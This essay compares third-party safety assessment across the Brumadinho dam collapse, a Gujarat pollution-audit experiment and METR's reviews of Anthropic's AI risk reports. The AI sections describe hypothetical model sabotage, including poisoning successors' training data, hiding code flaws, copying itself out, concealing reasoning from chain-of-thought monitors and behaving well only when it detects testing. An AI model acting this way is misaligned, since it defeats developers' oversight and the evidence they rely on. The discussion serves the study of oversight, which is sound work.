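A dam with a factor of safety of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for Dam I in its August 2018 audit, according to *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019). The figure was for "undrained" conditions, in which water cannot escape from the tailings quickly enough to relieve the pressure. If the tailings were 8% weaker than TÜV SÜD assumed, the dam would have no margin. Emerman, a consultant, compares the 1.09 with the Canadian Dam Association's recommended minimum of 1.5, at which the tailings could be a third weaker than assumed before the dam had no margin.

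TÜV SÜD instead used a minimum factor of safety of 1.05. It cited a scientific article reporting that a common way of calculating the factor sometimes gave results slightly above or below the exact value. TÜV SÜD reasoned that a result above 1.05 would allow for this error, and concluded that the dam was stable.

The margin covered errors in the calculation method but not uncertainty about the tailings. CIAEA, an investigating committee that Vale set up after the collapse, found that the article was "not intended to establish minimum factors of safety" (Müller-Hoff, 2020, *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?*).

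Much about the tailings was uncertain. According to the prosecutors, the mine's operators had deposited waste without proper control from 1976 to 2005, leaving loose layers between firmer ones. TÜV SÜD used average values for the strength of the saturated tailings, which can hide a weak layer.

The calculation also depended on the water pressure inside the dam, and TÜV SÜD knew that the measurements were unreliable. Some records put the water above ground level, many were missing, and nobody had managed to resolve the inconsistencies. Workers had incorrectly installed all the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage pipes, and some of the siphons on the drains were upside down. Earlier auditors had reported the drainage faults, but Vale had not corrected them. Nobody had studied the foundations before construction.

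TÜV SÜD had therefore done far more than QinetiQ did on the Nimrod. Its staff described the physical faults, questioned the data, carried out a stability analysis and wrote 126 pages on their findings. They also recommended repairs, better monitoring and a study of what might trigger liquefaction. But these findings cast doubt on the 1.09. TÜV SÜD's own evidence made the third available answer, that the data did not support a conclusion, easier to defend than a guarantee of stability.

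Vale called the audit "routine" and told reporters that it had followed the recommendations, according to Insurance Journal's *Audit of Burst Brazil Tailings Dam Raised Concerns over Drainage, Monitoring* (2019). Even if Vale had followed them, repairing drains and fitting new sensors would not have justified the 1.05 minimum.

### Warnings since 2003

CIAEA found that Vale had known about the dam's weakness for years. In 2003 an external auditor recommended a liquefaction analysis and reported that the factor of safety was below satisfactory. One auditor called the low figure "extremely uncomfortable" because of the buildings downstream. The consultancy Geoconsultoria studied liquefaction in 2006. An auditor asked for another study every year from 2010 to 2013, and in 2014 Geoconsultoria produced one by reinterpreting data from 2005. Müller-Hoff notes that Vale had raised the dam twice since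 the data were collected.

Geoconsultoria ran new tests in 2016, and the first results were unfavourable. It then switched to a method that CIAEA called "questionable", obtained a satisfactory factor of safety and certified the dam. A consultant working for Geoconsultoria had recommended another method, which CIAEA said would have indicated imminent failure.

Geoconsultoria had also designed parts of the dam it was certifying, and its founder sat on Vale's expert panel on dam safety, which gave opinions on matters involving the firm. The British code of practice bars assessors from giving specific design advice, to prevent this mixture of roles. The Minas Gerais rule on independence concerned whether the auditor was on the mine owner's staff, so Geoconsultoria could meet it.

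Vale created CIAEA, though an outside firm helped select its members, and released only a summary of the committee's report. Vale also had an interest in sharing the blame with its consultants. The committee's criticisms of Vale are therefore more persuasive than its criticisms of the auditors, except where other documents support the latter, as Emerman's summary does on the 1.05 minimum.

### Looking for someone to sign

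Another consultancy, Potamos, worked on the dam's risks before TÜV SÜD signed the declaration that it was stable. A document from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, quotes a Ms Moreti on a meeting with more than 20 people from Vale and an outside expert. She described it as one more attempt to change her team's methods. The document also quotes a Potamos director, who wrote that "Bureau", the firm carrying out the dam's periodic safety review, was responsible for deciding whether to accept Potamos's work and Vale's suggestions. The prosecutors attribute that review to TÜV SÜD.

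BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that two other companies declined to certify the dam and lost their contracts. Yet the prosecutors list six declarations from external audits of Dam I between September 2017 and September 2018, three by the engineering firm Tractebel followed by three by TÜV SÜD, and all six are positive. A regulator who saw only these declarations would have thought the auditors agreed.

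A client who can choose its auditor doesn't need to find a dishonest one. Suppose that each qualified firm has a 70% chance of refusing to certify a particular doubtful dam. If the regulator picks one firm at random, the chance of approval is 30%. If the owner can approach three firms in turn and use the first approval, and the firms judge independently, the chance rises to

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

All three firms could be giving their honest opinion. The owner benefits by discarding the refusals, and benefits more if firms learn that refusing means losing the contract.

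### Contracts and pressure

TÜV SÜD's staff were worried about the result before they signed. Fox News (2019) published translations of their internal emails. In May 2018 one employee wrote that the liquefaction studies were nearly finished, "but everything points that it won't pass". The results "leave us in a very vulnerable position", according to another email two days later. TÜV SÜD issued its first positive declaration in June.

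According to ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), the emails also suggest that employees feared losing Vale's business if they refused. ECCHR, a European human rights organisation, is a party to the dispute because it has filed a criminal complaint over the certification. But the BBC also found some evidence that the inspectors worried about contracts.

Vale bought design and consultancy work from TÜV SÜD as well as audits. CIAEA found that one of these contracts was dated the day after a meeting at which Vale reportedly pressed TÜV SÜD to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD issued the certificate soon afterwards. Müller-Hoff, who works for ECCHR, says a consultancy contract from about that time was considerably larger than the audit.

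The dates do not prove that Vale gave TÜV SÜD a contract in return for a signature, since the companies may have been negotiating the contract for some time. But the arrangement gave TÜV SÜD a strong reason to keep Vale happy even if nobody made an explicit offer. The Vale department that supervised the dam auditors also hired the same companies for other services. British defence project teams have a similar conflict when they pay the auditors of their own equipment.

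According to ECCHR's account of the criminal investigation, TÜV SÜD also lowered its standard so that the dam would pass. If so, it did the reverse of EDF, which set its threshold for new cracks at Hunterston B before it saw the inspection results. A minimum of 1.05 might have been debatable if TÜV SÜD had fixed it in advance, but it would be much harder to defend if the company chose it after calculating 1.09.

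In March 2019, less than two months after the collapse, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". Fear of liability may explain part of this change in position, but the letter is still an unusually direct admission of how TÜV SÜD's engineers had been choosing their numbers.

### TÜV SÜD's defence and the court cases

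TÜV SÜD has defended the declaration, saying it described the dam's condition when the company sent it to Vale, and has pointed to the "very comprehensive" report that accompanied it. In November 2019 its chief executive, Axel Stepken, said that an internal review had cleared the company of responsibility. TÜV SÜD has since stopped offering dam safety inspections, according to Claims Journal (2021).

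The defence has some force, because Vale received a long list of faults along with the declaration and was responsible for correcting them. Vale also knew how close its offices were to the dam. But the assessor had to declare on the form whether stability was guaranteed, and the state used the answer in deciding which dams to inspect. The detail in the report does not excuse a declaration that its findings failed to support.

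Prosecutors in Minas Gerais brought charges in early 2020 against both companies and 16 people, including five TÜV SÜD employees accused of homicide. Disputes over which court had jurisdiction delayed the trial for years. Hearings began on 23 February 2026 and are due to run until 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). That report lists 17 defendants, while ECCHR lists 16. In June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took up requests that could invalidate the criminal case, according to Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026).

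In Germany, the victims' relatives and ECCHR filed a criminal complaint in October 2019. By May 2026 the Munich prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges, and ECCHR warned that a ten-year time limit was approaching.

A civil case in Munich has moved further. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead (*Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). They argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have led to evacuations and restrictions on the mine. At a hearing in May, the court said it would hear evidence from a technical expert and from TÜV SÜD employees. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reported on 1 December that the engineers who had certified the dam were to testify in Munich. Their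 evidence may help settle how much the commercial pressure mattered.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Many accounts of failed audits leave doubt about whether the auditor's contract influenced the report, because nobody can observe what the auditor would have written under a different one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by changing the auditors' contracts for a random half of the factories in their study.

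Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution board. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

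Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the pollution board introduced four changes:

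- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

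Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of control factories, whose auditors did not expect them, so that the researchers could compare the accuracy of both groups. The first two rows below cover all the pollutants, and their percentages are calculated from the researchers' estimates. The last two rows cover dust particles in chimney gas.

| Share of readings | Factory hired the auditor | New scheme |
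|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to the repeat measurement | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new scheme cut that gap by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. At the control factories, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings above the limit, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors reported so many readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, that they were evidently making up numbers that would satisfy the law without attracting attention. The practice continued under the new scheme, whose auditors still reported far more readings in this range than the engineers found.

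Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory in the new scheme than at one that had hired them. This is perhaps the most useful result for judging safety assessors, because it shows that the same firm's reliability depended on its terms of work, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

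### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new scheme. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

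The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so an accurate report put those factories at the greatest risk. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty. Better audits would probably have achieved less if the board had routinely ignored them.

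### Which of the changes worked?

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the changes separately, and argued that some would not work alone. Central payment would do little if factories could still shop for a lenient auditor. Repeat measurements would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

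The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at factories in the new scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the control group. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, provided nothing else changed for those factories at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one control factory became more accurate at others, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

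Extra pay alone is an unlikely explanation. A firm that had previously skipped the measurements had to spend about 26,000 rupees to do them properly, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. On average, it would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent its readings. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that the researchers cite similarly found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

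Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond often pays the agency that rates it. One study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and another that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Another study found that, within one agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Both studies predate the Gujarat results, and neither assigned the payment arrangements at random, but they show that the problem extends beyond Indian factories and beyond auditors who invent measurements.

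### From pollution readings to safety judgements

A second engineer can measure the same chimney within days and find out whether the auditor was right. Nobody can check a judgement about a rare catastrophe so quickly. Suppose that a careful assessor approves only dams with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year, while a lax one approves dams with a 1-in-1,000 chance. Each approves 20 dams, and we watch them for ten years, giving 200 dam-years. The chance of seeing no failures is

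0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 98% for the careful assessor,

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% for the lax one.

Although the lax assessor's dams are ten times as dangerous, both assessors will probably have had no accidents after a decade. A bonus for having no accidents would usually reward them equally, so a safety regulator could not copy the Gujarat bonus by basing it on whether dams collapse.

It could repeat parts of the assessor's work, such as the water pressure readings or the stability calculation, but this would miss some of the most important mistakes. At Brumadinho, a second engineer who used the same data and method might well have obtained 1.09 again and judged TÜV SÜD's work accurate. The doubtful step was treating 1.05 as an adequate minimum. To test that, the second engineer would have to judge the dam before seeing TÜV SÜD's conclusion, and the regulator would need to see both opinions.

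Paying assessors to agree with each other would create a different problem. Two reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX could both have taken the assumption of a four-second pilot response from official guidance and earned bonuses for matching. An assessor who suspected that the figure was wrong would lose money by saying so. This is less of a problem for pollution auditors, because the repeat measurement is reasonably close to the truth. For safety judgements, it would be better to use a second review to find disagreements and require somebody to resolve them with evidence.

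Random assignment and central payment should be easier to transfer because they do not depend on measuring the truth. They would stop an owner from replacing an auditor who refused to sign, but they need a supply of suitable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas very few people are qualified to assess the graphite cores at Hunterston B or to review risk reports on Anthropic's AI models, as the AI evaluation organisation METR does. In such fields, random assignment could easily select an assessor who lacked the necessary knowledge. A regulator could instead choose from a short list, which would still keep the decision away from the client.

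The Gujarat scheme would also need a rule for companies like TÜV SÜD. It fixed the audit fee, but an assessor may hope to earn more from the same client through consultancy. A regulator would have to restrict consultancy for that client for a period before and after the assessment. The regulator could also require every firm that an owner approaches to report whether it refused to certify, so that the owner could not hide refusals.

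## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it, has reviewed several safety arguments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic does not pay METR, which avoids the conflict of interest over fees that auditors faced at Brumadinho and in Gujarat. But Anthropic decides what METR may see, and for some reviews it could have stopped METR from publishing.

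Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. In each report, the company claims that its models pose little risk of causing a catastrophe, and supports this with smaller claims, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. METR published its first review of a risk report in October 2025 and its latest in November 2026.

METR had much less freedom in its earlier work with AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to think of it as having "audited" Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

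### The pilot of 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report in the summer of 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. According to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, it published the report with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

The report examined the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered nine ways a model acting against its developers' intentions could set up a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors, hide a weakness in code, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic thought the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

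According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR's staff the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it used to rule out a higher level of danger. The staff could also speak to Apollo Research, another outside group, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

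METR then drew up what it called an assurance checklist, a list of the assumptions it expected its judgement to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous tasks. Another was that Anthropic had told METR about any surprising ability that would affect the risk. Several concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering.

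Anthropic relied on the chain of thought to catch bad behaviour. If a model writes "I will hide this error from the user", a person or another program can read the sentence and step in. But if the developer penalises the model for writing such sentences during training, the model may stop hiding errors, or it may keep hiding them and stop writing about it. In the second case, the reasoning no longer reveals the bad behaviour.

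Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest example in the reviews of a question about an assumption changing the argument. METR could not have found the answer itself because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records, and Anthropic had no particular reason to look again until someone asked.

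METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The method is sound, but the sample was very small, because METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the company's.

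METR had to take some figures on trust, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which METR could not directly verify. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently it is used, so a large jump would have been a reason to expect new abilities.

### Separate grades for information and reasoning

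METR gave each major claim two grades, one for whether Anthropic had provided enough clear information and one for whether the reasoning supported the claim. It then recorded whether it agreed with the claim. Three of the results show why separating these judgments is useful.

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Sufficient | Significant issue | Mostly agreed |
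| Opus 4 adds little risk by poisoning the training data of later models | Significant issue | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk overall | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agreed |

A single grade would have hidden the difference between two problems METR found. Anthropic could fix the problem with training data by explaining what a model would have to do to poison the data. More information would not fix the claim about hidden reasoning, because METR thought the claim covered less than Anthropic needed it to.

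An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, so the total fell from 23 to 12 as Anthropic revised its report. Some of the final 12 were new, so the drop does not show exactly how many issues Anthropic resolved. If three were new, for example, Anthropic resolved 14 of the original 23. The counts also do not distinguish objections that led to new evidence from those that led to clearer wording.

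Two of the three significant issues that remained were about what a model might do without writing it down. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned in training to hide bad intentions almost by instinct, without planning the concealment in words. A model might also be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness", without writing this down. It might then behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, so an accurate test result wouldn't show how it behaves outside the test. The third issue was the missing explanation of how hard it would be to poison training data or sabotage safety research.

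METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm. That was a reasonable judgement in 2025, but this argument becomes weaker as models become more capable.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether any removed passage affected METR's own disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence on how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR, so readers could tell that a claim rested on numbers they had not seen.

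### The same doubt in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR published a review of the version dated 11 February 2026 and another of a revised version that it received on 3 March. For the second review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

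METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the February version. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed most with the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for signs that a model acts against its developers' wishes. METR feared that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

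METR had raised the same doubt about Opus 4 five months earlier. By March it also had some evidence that the assessment was missing things, because it knew of minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the tests had not caught. If tests miss small problems that others later find, they have probably also missed some that nobody has found yet. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning more deeply.

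METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is decent evidence against frequent, obvious problems but much weaker evidence against deliberate sabotage, since a model able to plan sabotage would presumably avoid causing a visible incident in its first month.

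### Could Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also addressed the danger that a model might automate research and development. If AI could do the work of research staff, AI or weapons technology might advance much faster than people could manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not close to doing so. The company treated automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

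The first of these claims had become difficult to test. Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, is largely about what can be concluded from that survey.

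The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, each would have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The responses would have been the same if everyone had thought the chance was one in a thousand. Arguing that a risk is "very low" requires distinguishing between these cases, which was impossible from the survey responses. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

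Five of the 16 participants did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and wrote afterwards that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". The company had counted the missing answer as a no.

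| | Below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic questioned the five again | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake favoured Anthropic's claim, and no outside reader could have found it from the published report, though one answer in 16 would not have changed the overall result much. In its original review, METR treated the mistake as a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

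The follow-up questions were also a problem, because Anthropic asked them only of the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If those five misread the threshold, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction, but Anthropic didn't ask them. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think anyone had pressured these five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges, and it rated this a minor issue.

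The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the capability level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and its opening line described staff's answers as one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which made it clear which answer the company expected.

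METR gave less weight to the number of respondents, but it is easy to see how little 16 people can rule out. If one in ten of all the relevant staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have contained none of them about 19% of the time:

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19.

METR also doubted that staff could reliably estimate how AI affects their own work, even when they answer honestly. It based this on its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially doubtful when people who had not used a model for long guessed at the most it might achieve with better tools.

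### The gap in the argument

METR also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong threshold, so a better survey would not have fixed the whole argument. AI could dramatically speed up research well before automating all of it. For example, METR imagined a model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time carrying out experiments and 20% deciding what to try. If AI cut the time spent on experiments to almost nothing, the same people could do up to five times as much research. Anthropic's claim would still be true because their jobs would not be fully automated, but much of the danger it was worried about would already exist.

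METR also objected to the inference from AI research to other fields. It thought AI research would probably be automated early, but it wanted Anthropic to make the case explicitly, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR did not examine this inference in depth because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological and chemical weapons.

### Right answer, inadequate evidence

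METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results for Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

The two judgements are consistent, and METR was right to keep them separate. Public use is also better evidence on this question than it was on sabotage, because if Opus 4.6 could have done a junior researcher's job, many of its users would have had good reason to notice and report it.

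This kind of evidence comes from months of public use, so it can't support a company's decision to release a model in the first place. METR began its official review on 6 March, shared a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published on 8 May. Its conclusions applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had by then.

The outside evidence also made METR's grades more lenient. METR defines a critical issue as one likely to change the report's main conclusion. Once METR had other grounds for accepting that conclusion, a flaw in Anthropic's argument could not easily count as critical, however serious it was. METR acknowledged that without those grounds it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it. The February argument would probably have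 scored worse than "significant issues" suggests if METR had followed the nuclear inspectors' rule of rating the original submission.

METR handled Anthropic's corrections more carefully. On 27 April it gave the company two versions of its review. One covered the report as it stood, and the other left out two objections, including the one about the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. It is risky for an assessor to drop a finding because of a promise, but METR published both versions, explained the differences, and told readers to rely on the original.

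### Who pays METR, and what else it depends on

METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

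METR is financially much more independent of Anthropic than TÜV SÜD was of Vale, because it has no audit fee to lose and no consultancy to sell. But if Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test public models but could not read internal documents or question staff. A reviewer who knows this may press only its most important objections. No published evidence shows that METR has softened a finding for this reason.

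Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

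The last point is hard to dispute. Unlike ONR at Hunterston, METR had no power to stop Anthropic from releasing any of these models. The charge about social ties is harder to assess. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public and in detail, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it agreed with the company's overall view of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. An honest reviewer would have done so if the models really were low-risk, but so would a reviewer that felt free to criticise the argument but not the result. The reviews so far don't show which explanation is right, because none of them concerned a model that METR thought highly dangerous.

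### A veto that Anthropic never used

Anthropic receives METR's reviews before the public does because METR signed a nondisclosure agreement. The terms have changed from one review to the next.

| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, checklist, one interview | Check for confidential information | Made no changes |
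| May 2026 | Report, private supplement, correspondence | Redaction and veto | Used neither |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the August report only | Redaction and veto | Used neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Removed most of the key evidence from a companion assessment |

In 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information and would not approve or reject conclusions. By May 2026, Anthropic had a general right to block publication. METR disliked this and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

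A veto can affect a review even if no one uses it, because the reviewer knows that the company could suppress the whole document. Anthropic limited this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had not appeared.

Anthropic had more say over the text in other METR work. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR (2026) disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page. METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

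Anthropic also controls the scope of the reviews. It writes the risk reports, decides what private material to share and chooses which sections to open to review. METR's May review covered one section of the February report and left out the two on chemical and biological weapons. That made some sense given METR's expertise, but those sections needed a reviewer too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests) had a gap it had failed to notice for eleven months, and revised its view of the chemical and biological risk. An outside reviewer of the chemical and biological sections might have missed the gap too, but METR could not have found it by reviewing a different section.

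METR also has evidence from its own testing. In March 2026, it tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported finding several new vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 pilot report in parallel with METR. Anthropic published that review and gave METR an unredacted draft. It also shared an internal review of the February 2026 report. Anthropic was more open about its internal reviews than EDF was at Hunterston.

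The internal review is useful to an outsider because the staff who wrote it know where the weak points are. METR also asked whether any employee had used the company's whistleblowing channels to complain about the pilot report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy. That answer is informative only to the extent that employees trust the channels, which one interview could not establish.

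For the August 2026 report, Anthropic added its own model as a reviewer, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well catch contradictions and gaps that tired human readers miss, but its opinion cannot count as independent here, because the report assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes.

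### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published this report on 14 August. It ran to 186 pages, covered February to July, and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR's reviews of two sections came out on 20 October and 5 November, the second almost twelve weeks after the report.

The October review dealt with misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only the internal version of the report. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. A review on that basis can test whether an argument is coherent, but it can't catch the kind of error METR found in 2025, when it learned by asking about training records that one of the company's answers was wrong.

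METR reviewed automated research again in November, this time with far more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up progress this way while people still ran the research. Anthropic had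 argued then that a model unable to automate research fully could not be very dangerous.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. Anyone comparing the two reports therefore has to check the thresholds as well as the models' capabilities, much as campaigners at Hunterston had to track EDF's limit on cracked bricks.

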